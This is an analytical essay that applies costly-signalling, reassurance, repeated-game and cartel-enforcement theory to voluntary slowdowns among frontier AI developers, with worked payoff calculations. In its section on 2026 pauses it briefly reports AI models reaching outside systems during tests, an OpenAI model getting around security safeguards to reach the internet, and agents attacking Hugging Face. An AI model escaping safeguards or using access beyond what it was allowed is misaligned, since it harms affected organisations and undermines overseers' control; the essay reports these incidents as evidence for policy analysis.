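In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon distinguished two ways of sending a costly signal, an act that an untrustworthy party would be less willing to perform than a trustworthy one. A leader can sink costs by doing something expensive now, such as mobilising troops, or tie his hands by ensuring that he will suffer later if he breaks his word, for instance by making a public vow that voters will punish him for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war, because a leader who would be punished for backing down may find that he can't.

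Sunk costs work better for threats than for promises of restraint. A government that cares about a territory gains more from convincing its opponent than a bluffer does, so it will pay more to do so. With promises of restraint, the dishonest side can gain more from being believed. Suppose developer B can win A's trust by throwing money away, and that without this trust both will race and get 2 each. An honest B has the payoffs of the assurance game and would get 4 from joint restraint, so it would pay up to 2. A dishonest B has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and would get 5 by racing against a trusting A, so it would pay up to 3. A dishonest developer would therefore spend any sum that an honest one would. If A saw B spend 2.5, it should conclude that B was planning to cheat.

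A costly act is reassuring only if it would hurt a dishonest actor more than an honest one. Delaying a training run may meet this test, because a developer that cares most about leading loses the most by waiting. Giving charity as much money as the delay would cost wouldn't meet it.

Tying hands removes A's need to know which kind of developer it faces. If B accepts a penalty of more than 1 for racing against a rival that holds back, a dishonest B no longer gains by cheating. An honest B would incur the penalty only if observers wrongly accused it, but that risk may still make it hesitate.

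### How large the first step must be

Kydd's model of reassurance deals with promises directly. Neither player knows whether the other is trustworthy. A trustworthy player would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit one. They play two rounds, so each can judge the other by the first before playing the second.

The stakes in the first round have to be high enough that an untrustworthy player won't cooperate just to set up a more profitable betrayal, but low enough that a trustworthy player won't be afraid to cooperate.

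The two developers' payoffs show how narrow the range can be. Suppose each thinks the other is equally likely to be trustworthy (assurance-game payoffs) or untrustworthy (prisoner's-dilemma payoffs). Each developer expects a trustworthy rival to show restraint in the first round, and to do so again in the second only if both did in the first. It expects an untrustworthy rival to race in both rounds. The table gives a developer's total expected payoff over the two rounds, with the second round's stakes set at 1.

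| Stakes of the first round | Trustworthy, restrains first | Trustworthy, races first | Untrustworthy, restrains first | Untrustworthy, races first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.25 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 5.75 | 6.5 | 7.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 12.5 |

When the first step has stakes of 0.5, against 1 for the later bargain, an untrustworthy developer does better by showing restraint first and cheating later, so a developer's early restraint isn't evidence that it is trustworthy. At stakes of 3, even a trustworthy developer races. Early restraint distinguishes the two only when the first step's stakes are between 1 and 2. On these numbers, a token gesture is useless because the first step must put at least as much at risk as the bargain that follows.

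Kydd applied his theory to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government that hoped to invade Western Europe would have been much less willing to give up those tanks than one that did not, so the cuts were stronger evidence of peaceful intent than earlier declarations.

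### How far one act should move a belief

Few real acts completely distinguish trustworthy actors from untrustworthy ones. How much an observer should learn from an act depends on how much more likely one kind of actor is than the other to perform it.

Suppose A starts with a trust of 0.5 in B, and B then delays a training run. If a trustworthy developer would do this with probability 0.8 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.3, Bayes' rule gives A's new level of trust:

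(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

That is above two-thirds, so A can hold back, provided a trustworthy B would too. Now suppose an untrustworthy developer would delay with probability 0.6, perhaps because its computers were busy anyway. The same delay then raises A's trust to only 0.40 / 0.70, or about 0.57, so A races.

For A's trust to rise from 0.5 to two-thirds, a trustworthy developer must be at least twice as likely as an untrustworthy one to perform the act. If A is more suspicious and starts at 0.4, the act must be at least three times as likely to come from a trustworthy developer, and the stronger of the two signals above raises A's trust only to 0.64, just short of the threshold. Inaction also affects A's trust, which falls from 0.5 to 0.22 if B could have sent that stronger signal but didn't.

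Weak signals can add up. Three acts of the weaker kind would raise A's trust from 0.5 to 0.70 if they were independent. But if B paused three times for the same reason, such as poor security, A would learn very little from the second and third pauses that it had not learned from the first.

### What the developers held back in 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, again ruled out stopping AI development but called for slowing it enough to keep it safe. He presented what Anthropic had done on its own as "first steps" that it hopes to formalise over time. The main ones were these:

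- Anthropic put off pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (making a model behave in line with human values and intent). Amodei said that no particular incident lay behind the decision, and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January.
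- It stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei called the delays "costly".
- After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Lotz reported that he described this wait as experimental. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt.
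- It moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment and security, and more than 100 others are to follow, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article openly hostile to the company.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the usual gap is three months, the delay uses up nearly half of it. The 14-day wait is a smaller sacrifice, since researchers can keep using the previous model and lose only the new one's improvements over it. But the wait still restricts a valuable research tool. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought most of the acceleration came from AI helping to do the research.

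Anthropic had paused some work before. Its IPO prospectus, filed in October, disclosed that four of its models had reached outside computer systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company then suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that such temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions.

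OpenAI's pauses came in quick succession after its own failures. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August over its agents' escape and shifted resources to safety. In September it stopped training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that on 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

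On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They describe the September pause as a real competitive disadvantage and admit that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, as Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reported.

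Google kept releasing models, although Google DeepMind's Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's first essay. Freedom Bunker counts four frontier models released in the Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because Google's rivals also kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. On 9 November Anthropic followed with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the second only for vetted organisations. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, said the company had called for "pacing, not pausing". Amodei (2026) had likewise written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that pacing does not mean halting training. The releases therefore don't prove that Anthropic broke its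 word, nor do they show whether Google delayed a training run without announcing it.

### Four ways to read the restraint

Observers have explained the delays in at least four ways.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere caution | Expensive delays even without a breach, and extensions when safety work falls behind | Training resumes on schedule with the safety work unfinished |
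| Commercial positioning | Cheap restraint, announced when the company is selling something | A delay that clearly loses customers or revenue |
| A bid for favourable regulation | Restraint that comes with requests for rules and lapses if lawmakers refuse | Restraint that continues after they refuse |
| A halt forced by security failures | Pauses that follow a breach and end once engineers have repaired the fault | A pause with no breach behind it |

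OpenAI's two training pauses fit the last explanation best, since a breach gives any company its own reasons to stop for a while. If a trustworthy developer would pause after a breach with probability 0.95 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.85, seeing the pause raises an observer's probability that the developer is trustworthy only from 0.5 to 0.53.

A breach does not always lead to a halt. Google disclosed in September that one of its models had broken into three companies in May during a security test, and it went on to release the Gemini 4 models. That suggests OpenAI had some choice about whether to halt. The comparison is rough, because the attack on Hugging Face by a large swarm of OpenAI's agents was more serious. The cancelled rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of caution than the training pauses, since OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold. But releasing it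 also carried a risk, because customers might have blamed OpenAI for anything the model did without permission.

OpenAI was also short of computing power. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for its Astra model was so high. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman was discussing a voluntary slowdown with his staff that same week. A company in this position gives up less by pausing, because it can use the idle machines to serve customers. Records of how OpenAI used those machines would help show how much it gave up. The sacrifice was small if most of them went to paying customers, but real if safety researchers got them.

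The forced-halt explanation is weaker for Anthropic, since Amodei says no incident or credible concern about one prompted the six-week delay. The difference is less clear than he suggests, because Anthropic's models had breached outside systems earlier in the year and the company knew its security needed work. But it had no new emergency in the autumn that would have made any developer stop.

The case for commercial positioning is more serious. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that the products that make money arrived on time. Anthropic had also gone public eleven days before the essay, raising $81 billion. Freedom Bunker quotes a harsher social media post, which claims that Anthropic missed its schedule and called the delay restraint.

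The share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. If investors reward a company for announcing restraint, an untrustworthy company will want to announce some too, which makes it harder to treat the delay as a costly signal. But the rise is hard to interpret because, as Tech Trenches notes, MSCI was adding the shares to its indexes that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy them.

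Anthropic's prospectus is the best evidence that the delay was real. On 26 October, more than three weeks before the shares began trading, the company told investors it had chosen to delay pre-training a new model for more than a month to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It listed this as a risk and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. A company trying to sell shares has little reason to invent bad news, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Even Tech Trenches accepts on these grounds that some change took place.

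The legal risk matters because a rival sees the announcement of a delay, not the delay itself. Suppose a trustworthy developer has a 0.8 chance of delaying and announcing it, while an untrustworthy one has a 0.3 chance of really delaying and a 0.2 chance of pretending to. The announcement then raises the rival's estimate that the developer is trustworthy from 0.5 to only 0.62. If the threat of a lawsuit cuts the chance of pretending to 0.05, the estimate rises to 0.70, which is enough for restraint. Even then, the announcement is evidence only that a delay took place, not of the reason for it, since a schedule that slipped for technical reasons would look much the same from outside.

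Suspicion of AI companies' calls for regulation predates the delay. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance or of marketing through fear. In September David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to bend regulation to the industry's advantage.

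Anthropic met part of Sacks's challenge by delaying alone. A company that wants a favourable law might still find that sacrifice worthwhile, since Amodei asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic now waits 14. But such a law would slow Anthropic too. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately in October was weaker than what Amodei later asked for in public. That makes his essay less reliable evidence of what Anthropic wants, but it doesn't suggest a plan to burden rivals with heavy rules.

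Some evidence also suggests sincerity. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi took the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but leave the rest of pacing to the whole industry. The 14-day wait goes slightly further than that. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei says it probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. If he is right about the lead, Anthropic gave up more by holding back Mythos than it did in the six weeks. In a review of the November essay, thezvi judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice because of circumstances.

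A mixture of motives seems most likely for Anthropic. Its executives can be worried about their next model and also pleased that the worry makes good publicity. A rival only has to judge how likely an untrustworthy developer would have been to do the same, not how much each motive mattered. That probability is high for OpenAI's training pauses and lower for Anthropic's delay, but perhaps not low enough for the delay to make a doubtful rival more than two-thirds confident that Anthropic is trustworthy.

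January will provide a better test, but only if Anthropic extends the delay. If it does so while Google or OpenAI pulls ahead, commercial positioning will be hard to believe as a motive, because Anthropic will have given up more and the publicity will have faded. If it starts training in January, all four explanations remain possible, since the safety work may simply have gone to plan. Evidence that this work met a standard set in advance would help distinguish between them, as would a log of what Anthropic used each new model for during the model's first 14 days, though Amodei's essay did not commit the company to publishing one.

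### Intent today and freedom tomorrow

Even if everyone believes a signal, a rival may learn little from it about how the sender will act next year. Anthropic's six-week delay is a sunk cost. Once it is over, it doesn't stop the company from training as fast as it can, and having fallen behind may make the company more eager to catch up. A delay in November can show that Anthropic has the assurance-game payoffs at that time. But if a breakthrough in spring makes a lead worth more than joint restraint, an honest developer will have the same reason to race as a dishonest one.

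The 14-day wait comes closer to tying Anthropic's hands, because it is a public rule and employees or customers might object if the company dropped it. But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, which makes it easy to drop. The company also decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt.

Who controls a company affects how long its present intentions last. Citing the prospectus, thezvi reports that Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. This makes it hard for new shareholders to force the founders to abandon a delay, but it also leaves the founders free to change their minds.

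Anthropic has made much firmer commitments to growth. It owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of these contracts. It will pay nearly as much for the machines even if they sit idle, though it could use them to serve customers instead of training new models. On thezvi's reading, the prospectus also describes using AI to build better AI as the core of the business plan, and warns that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A rival could therefore believe that Amodei's caution is sincere and still expect Anthropic to speed up.

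OpenAI's statement of 30 November leaves the company similarly free. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and they asked every frontier laboratory to say the same. They set no numerical limit or date, and named nobody who could penalise OpenAI for going ahead.

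## Repeated dealings in place of an enforcer

If a developer breaks a slowdown, its rivals can penalise it by speeding up too, even without an outside enforcer. Because developers face the same rivals each quarter, they can make their restraint in the next quarter depend on whether those rivals held back in this one.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer gets 5 for racing while its rival holds back, 4 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. In a single round, a developer always does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Suppose two developers play this game every quarter without knowing which quarter will be the last, and each holds back until one of them races, then races in every quarter after that. Game theorists call this the grim strategy.

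A developer that keeps the agreement gets 4 every quarter. If d is its discount factor, that stream is worth 4/(1 − d) today. A developer that cheats gets 5 now and 2 in every later quarter. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

4/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + 2d/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 4 ≥ 5 − 3d, so d must be at least 1/3. At d = 0.9 per quarter, cooperation is worth 40 and cheating 23, because a side that cheats gains 1 once and then loses 2 in every later quarter.

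The threat needs no enforcer because carrying it out is in the victim's interest. Once a developer expects its rival to race, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The agreement also depends on there being no known last quarter. If both developers knew when the game would end, they would race in the final quarter whatever had happened before. They would then have nothing to lose by racing in the quarter before that, and the same reasoning would lead them to race in every earlier quarter.

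Repetition makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it, since two developers that both expect constant racing will still race. But it greatly reduces the trust they need. Suppose A thinks B either follows the grim strategy or races whatever happens. At d = 0.9 A's options are worth the following:

| A's strategy | B follows the grim strategy | B always races |
|---|---|---|
| Grim strategy | 40 | 18 |
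| Always race | 23 | 20 |

This is an assurance game. A does better to start by holding back if it thinks there is at least a 2/19 chance (about 11 percent) that B will do the same.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

The calculation so far assumes that everyone notices cheating at once. With a detection lag of L quarters, the cheat collects 5 for L quarters before the racing starts. Its total is then 5(1 − d^L)/(1 − d) + 2d^L/(1 − d), and keeping the agreement is at least as good when

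d^L ≥ 1/3

At a discount factor of d = 0.9 per quarter, the threat deters cheating that would stay hidden for 10 quarters (0.9^10 is about 0.35) but not 11 (0.9^11 is about 0.31). A party with this discount factor is fairly impatient, valuing a payoff a year away at only 66 percent of the same payoff today. At d = 0.95, the threat would deter cheating that stayed hidden for up to 21 quarters.

A training run lasting two and a half years seems hard to hide from competitors, and in this simple model two developers could sustain a slowdown even with rather poor monitoring. The model's weak point is its assumption that the game lasts long enough for the victim to respond.

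### When a lead ends the game

Suppose play ends after each quarter with probability 0.3, and nobody can punish anyone afterwards. Play could end this way in AI if one developer gained a lead its rivals could never close, perhaps because its models had begun to improve themselves faster than its rivals could improve theirs. The rivals could still race, but their racing would no longer hurt the leader.

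A developer now has to multiply each future payoff by the chance that the game lasts that long, so the effective discount factor falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Since 0.63² is about 0.40 and 0.63³ is about 0.25, the longest tolerable lag drops from 10 quarters to 2.

| Chance that play ends each quarter | Effective discount factor | Longest lag at which the threat deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 10 quarters |
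| 0.1 | 0.81 | 5 quarters |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 2 quarters |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1 quarter |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | None |

The trust each side needs also rises, from 11 percent to 45 percent at an ending probability of 0.3, even if everyone would notice a breach immediately.

The table still makes the agreement look stronger than it is, because it assumes that honest and dishonest developers fare equally well when the game ends. In reality, a developer that cheats is more likely to win the lead. Suppose the leader receives a prize when play ends, each developer has an even chance of winning it if both behave alike, and a developer racing alone is certain to win. With an ending probability of 0.3, cheating is then the better choice once the prize is worth about 18, even if the rival notices within a quarter. That prize is less than half the value of cooperating forever in the original game.

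No one knows whether a lead in AI could last. The gaps of a few months that Amodei describes would not end the repeated game, because rivals soon close them. The danger is that developers will believe the next lead will last. If two developers both put the chance of a decisive breakthrough at 70 percent each quarter, they have little reason to fear retaliation, even if their estimate is wrong.

### Powell on shifting power

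A lead can undermine a promise well before the lead becomes permanent. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) generalises Fearon's case of the rising state. He objects that anarchy is too vague an explanation for war if each war has its own kind of commitment problem, and he looks for a mechanism that many cases share.

In his model, two parties divide a benefit that arrives every period. Neither can commit to a future division. Each can use force to lock in a share, but using force destroys some of the benefit. The share that each can lock in changes over time.

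As in Fearon's example, the side that will soon be stronger may not be able to offer its rival enough today, because nobody will believe its promise to settle later for less than it could then take by force. In general, bargaining fails when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets as much as it could secure by force.

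When two very patient states face a single shift in power and war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, they fight if the rising side's chance of victory is about to increase by more than 25 percentage points.

Powell finds the same mechanism in two situations that look quite different:

- When the first to strike has an advantage, a state that chooses to go on talking hands that advantage to its opponent. Waiting is itself a shift in power.
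- Some concessions make the other side stronger. He mentions Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967. A state might accept one such concession if it could be sure that its opponent wouldn't use its new strength to demand more.

In the second case, however, Fearon had shown that states in his model never fight over such concessions if each small concession changes the balance only slightly; one side gradually gives way instead. Powell shows that war becomes possible if the balance jumps, as it might when a mountain pass changes hands. If fighting destroys a fixed share of the benefit, the jump has to be fairly large.

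Powell wrote about states and war, so his argument has to be adapted to AI developers. Developers have no armies, but either can lock in some payoff by racing now. Suppose A pulls ahead during a joint slowdown, for example by finding a better training method, and mutual racing would now bring it 3.5 a quarter instead of 2. If B carried out its threat to race, A would lose less than before. At d = 0.9, the threat deters A only if B can detect a breach within 3 quarters, compared with 10 before. If mutual racing would bring A 4 or more, the threat doesn't deter A at all, and A no longer needs the agreement.

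If B expects A to outgrow the agreement next year, B has a reason to race this year, while A still has something to lose. A technical discovery could therefore end a slowdown between two honest developers, even if neither intended to break the agreement.

One remedy is to limit the shift in power. A rising state can reduce its expected future strength, as states do when they create demilitarised zones or abandon armament programmes. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, presents a model in which shifts in power never lead to war if countries can negotiate over the things that determine their power. Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, reach a similar result for alliances. They argue that a new alliance rarely provokes its target into a preventive war, despite shifting power sharply, because the allies can compensate the target beforehand and limit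 how strong the alliance becomes or how quickly it takes effect.

Their example is German unification in 1990, which brought East Germany's territory into NATO. The Soviet Union accepted this in return for concessions, including large loans. Limits on NATO troops and a timetable for the Soviet withdrawal also helped. An equivalent for developers might be a ceiling on computing power, or an agreement that whoever finds a much better method shares its safety benefits. But a ceiling is another promise that the parties have to be able to check, whereas the recipient of money paid in advance keeps it whatever happens next.

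Benson and Smith add a less reassuring reason why preventive wars are rare. A fast shift in power gives the declining state the strongest motive to attack but little time to do so. By that logic, a rapid breakthrough may provoke no race only because the rival hears of it too late.

### Cartels and false alarms

We have so far assumed that developers race only after real cheating, but in practice the evidence of cheating is noisy. A data centre busy serving customers may look from outside like one running a secret training job, and a rival that mistakes it for one will retaliate against a developer that did nothing wrong.

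Cartels face this problem. Their members agree to produce less so that prices stay high, but each would gain by secretly selling more, and no court will enforce the deal. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that cannot see one another's output. They see only the market price, which falls when a firm overproduces but also when demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all produce as ordinary competitors for a fixed time, then restrict output again.

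No firm cheats in this model. Each firm can work out that the others gain nothing by overproducing, so they all know that a low price reflects weak demand. They start the price war anyway, because overproducing would become profitable if low prices had no consequences. Green and Porter therefore argue that recurrent price wars, usually read as evidence that a cartel keeps collapsing, can instead help keep it together.

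For example, they describe an industry with weekly prices in which the trigger has a 2.5 percent chance of going off each week and a price war lasts ten weeks. The firms would cooperate for 40 weeks on average and then fight for 10, which is about one price war a year. These figures roughly match Porter's estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s, which the two authors think fits their assumptions well. The match is suggestive, but they acknowledge that the model's direct use is severely limited because it requires a stable industry where firms choose only how much to produce.

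The cost of false alarms is easy to calculate for the two developers. Suppose that in each quarter there is a 0.1 chance that somebody misreads compliance as cheating, and that racing then becomes permanent. Constant racing is worth 20 at d = 0.9. The value V of cooperation must satisfy

V = 4 + 0.9 × (0.9V + 0.1 × 20)

where the first 0.9 is the discount factor and the second is the chance of a quarter without an alarm. Solving this gives V = 5.8/0.19, or about 30.5. Honest mistakes thus destroy nearly half of what the developers had gained by cooperating, since the value falls from 40 and racing alone would have brought 20. On average the slowdown lasts only ten quarters, although neither side ever breaks it.

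### How hard to punish

The obvious response to suspected cheating is to punish for a while and then resume cooperation. In Friedman's earlier theory of cartels, which Green and Porter discuss, firms instead abandon cooperation for good. If firms can see everything the others do, the threat of permanent punishment does no harm because nobody ever has to carry it out. But if they can suspect cheating by mistake, a false alarm ends cooperation permanently.

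Lighter punishment also has a drawback, because it deters cheating only if cheating is much more likely than honest conduct to set off an alarm. In the table, the false-alarm rate stays at 0.1 and d at 0.9, and both developers are assumed to see the same alarm.

| Response to an alarm | Value of cooperation | Chance per quarter of catching a cheat that deterrence requires |
|---|---|---|
| Race permanently | 30.5 | 21% |
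| Race for four quarters | 35.3 | 31% |
| Race for two quarters | 37.1 | 44% |
| Race for one quarter | 38.3 | 71% |
| Race permanently, but only after alarms in two successive quarters | 38.6 | 82% |

Developers can be forgiving when they have good evidence of whether others are cheating. When the evidence is poor, they have to choose between a harsh rule that will eventually punish an honest developer and a mild one that encourages cheating. But the last row shows that if the parties overlook a first alarm, a developer with a clean record can cheat for one quarter with almost no penalty, unless the cheating is nearly certain to set off that alarm.

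Hidden cheating also calls for longer punishment. Without false alarms, racing for three quarters is enough to deter a breach that stays hidden for a year. The punishment must last 11 quarters if the breach stays hidden for two years, and 26 quarters if it stays hidden for two and a half.

Tit-for-tat, in which each side copies what it thinks the other did last, handles errors badly. If A wrongly thinks that B raced, A races the next quarter. B responds by racing the quarter after that, when A has returned to restraint, and the two take turns racing until another error breaks the pattern. While they alternate, each averages a payoff of 2.5 a quarter, hardly better than constant racing.

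In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist George Downs argues that states facing doubtful evidence do better to demand more evidence before punishing, and then punish more heavily, than to reduce the penalty. This also holds in the example above. Suppose a stricter standard of proof cuts the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.02 but also cuts the chance of catching a cheat from 50 to 30 percent. Two quarters of racing no longer deter cheating, so the developers extend the punishment to three. Cooperation is now worth 39.1, compared with 37.1 under the looser standard.

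*Green Porter Model and APS1986*, a 2010 blog post, quotes the economist Pearce making the same point about cartels. Using a milder punishment more often is generally less efficient, because the looser trigger distinguishes good behaviour from bad less accurately.

Downs also sees why governments might not follow his advice. A leader who waits for strong evidence has to ignore some apparent violations, and opponents will accuse that leader of letting the other side cheat. Cooperation may then break down more often than necessary, as politicians retaliate for breaches that never happened. An AI company's board could put similar pressure on a chief executive who kept waiting for evidence while newspapers reported that a rival had resumed training.

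### Punishing one member of many

In an agreement between two developers, each knows whom to punish if the other cheats. With five, a developer that resumes racing to punish one cheat also harms the three others that kept their word. Green and Porter assume in their model that firms cannot single out a suspected cheat, so a price war hurts them all. *Response to Professors Meyer, Ohlin and Lorite Escorihuela*, an article on customary international law, accepts that direct reciprocity works only if states can aim their own non-compliance at the violator.

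More members also mean more false alarms. If observers mistake each member's compliance for a violation with probability 0.05 a quarter, the probability of at least one false alarm that quarter is about 0.1 with two developers and 0.23 with five. If any alarm ends the slowdown for good and the payoffs are otherwise the same, cooperation is worth only 26.6 to each of the five developers.

Developers also become less willing to punish cheating as their number grows. In the two-player game, the victim of cheating does better by racing. But if four developers out of five are holding back, they may still enjoy most of the benefit of a slower race, and each may prefer to overlook the fifth or leave the others to deal with it. Downs notes that a state's incentive to punish falls as membership grows. The problem is worst when nobody can exclude the violator from the benefit an agreement produces,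 such as cleaner air. Protection against an AI catastrophe would be such a benefit.

Members can, however, punish a breach without copying it. States that catch one member overfishing can fine it instead of overfishing themselves, or withhold the benefits of another agreement. Developers might shut a cheat out of shared security research while keeping the slowdown among themselves. Downs adds that members usually have different information about a suspected breach and will disagree about the right penalty, so a formal procedure for settling disputes can make their judgement more accurate and their response more consistent. Members still have to obey the result, and in his account the threat to withdraw cooperation remains the last resort.

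### When everyone complies with very little

Governments seem to keep most of their treaties without any of this machinery, and some scholars concluded that the emphasis on punishment was a mistake. The best known are Abram and Antonia Chayes, who wrote *On Compliance* (1993). These scholars regard poor compliance as a problem to manage, so their critics call them the managerial school.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is generally good but deny that this shows enforcement is unimportant. They compare the managerial school to a school board member who wants to cut spending on music. She goes to concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals, and in a district that made no cuts. Players in both districts make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that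 rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

The record of treaty compliance has the same selection problem as the record of alliances. Governments choose their treaties, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that the treaties required little. Downs and colleagues propose examining a treaty's depth of cooperation, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

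In one model of a tariff agreement, two countries would each charge a 100 percent tariff without a treaty. As the agreed cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, so larger cuts need longer punishment to sustain them. A 5 percent cut needs only two periods of punishment. Even with permanent punishment, the largest cut the countries can sustain is about 37 percent, at a discount factor of 0.95.

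The developers' game is similar. Suppose a token slowdown raises each side's payoff from 2 to only 2.4, and racing alone would bring 2.5. At d = 0.9, the threat of permanent racing sustains this agreement even if a breach stays hidden for 15 quarters. If a much deeper slowdown is worth 6 to each side but racing alone brings 10, the agreement holds only if a breach is detected within 6 quarters. An agreement that achieves more therefore needs faster detection, even though both sides value it far more.

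Downs and colleagues find the Cold War arms treaties mostly shallow. The interim agreement from the first round of strategic arms talks froze the number of land-based missile launchers at about the existing level. The treaty from the second round let each side increase its missiles with several independently aimed warheads by 40 percent and allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. They make a similar point about the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals, since most of the emissions cuts came before states ratified it.

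The main example of an ambitious treaty, the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, is less encouraging. It limited warships, and its members broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers each weighed about 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000. A Japanese and an Italian cruiser were each 20 percent larger than announced. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it knew of or suspected, so better monitoring would have helped only if somebody had been prepared to act on it.

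### What the managerial school can answer

Chayes and Chayes published their article three years before this criticism, but it contains several answers to it. They think most breaches result from ambiguous treaties, governments' lack of capacity to carry out what they signed, and changing circumstances, rather than deliberate attempts to exploit anyone. If so, clearer procedures, technical help and openness would do more good than sanctions, which only powerful states can impose and which may set off what they call, borrowing a phrase, "a long echo of alternating retaliations". The calculations above support this last worry, because a punishment triggered by an honest error harms two parties that both wanted to cooperate.

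They also argue that a party planning a violation expects to gain less if others will probably discover it, whether or not sanctions follow. That is true of a breach that works only in secret, but not of the prisoner's dilemma, where a developer that races collects 5 every quarter if its rival sees it racing and still holds back.

Downs doubts that honest difficulties are easy to tell apart from calculated violations. Negotiators sometimes leave a clause vague because they could not agree on it, and a government can later use that vagueness to excuse a violation. Capacity is partly a choice, since leaders decide how much to spend on carrying out a treaty. If they receive extra resources whenever they fall short, they may fall short more often. He adds that the rarity of sanctions proves little, because a threat that works never has to be carried out.

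To test the argument about depth, Downs and two colleagues examined 50 environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions, or only non-binding arbitration, and ten named specific sanctions or procedures. They measured depth by how much a treaty had changed behaviour, and its correlation with the strength of enforcement was 0.74. Downs calls this measure of depth crude. The correlation also doesn't establish that enforcement made deep cooperation possible, since governments may put more effort into both when they care about a problem.

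Trade provides similar evidence. Under the old world trade rules, either party to a dispute could block a ruling against it. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers, they also changed the rules so that rulings would take effect and retaliation would be authorised automatically unless every member objected.

The strongest evidence for the managerial side comes from later arms treaties. One eliminated a whole class of missiles in Europe, and another cut strategic warheads by 40 percent, with no formal provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the collapse of the Soviet system makes it hard to know what would have happened without the treaties. This is a fair objection to the example, but it doesn't support their own view. Agreements may also be enforced without formal clauses. Dai reads their article as saying that the expectation of punishment after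 a dramatic breach helped some American and Soviet agreements hold, even though the texts did not mention punishment.

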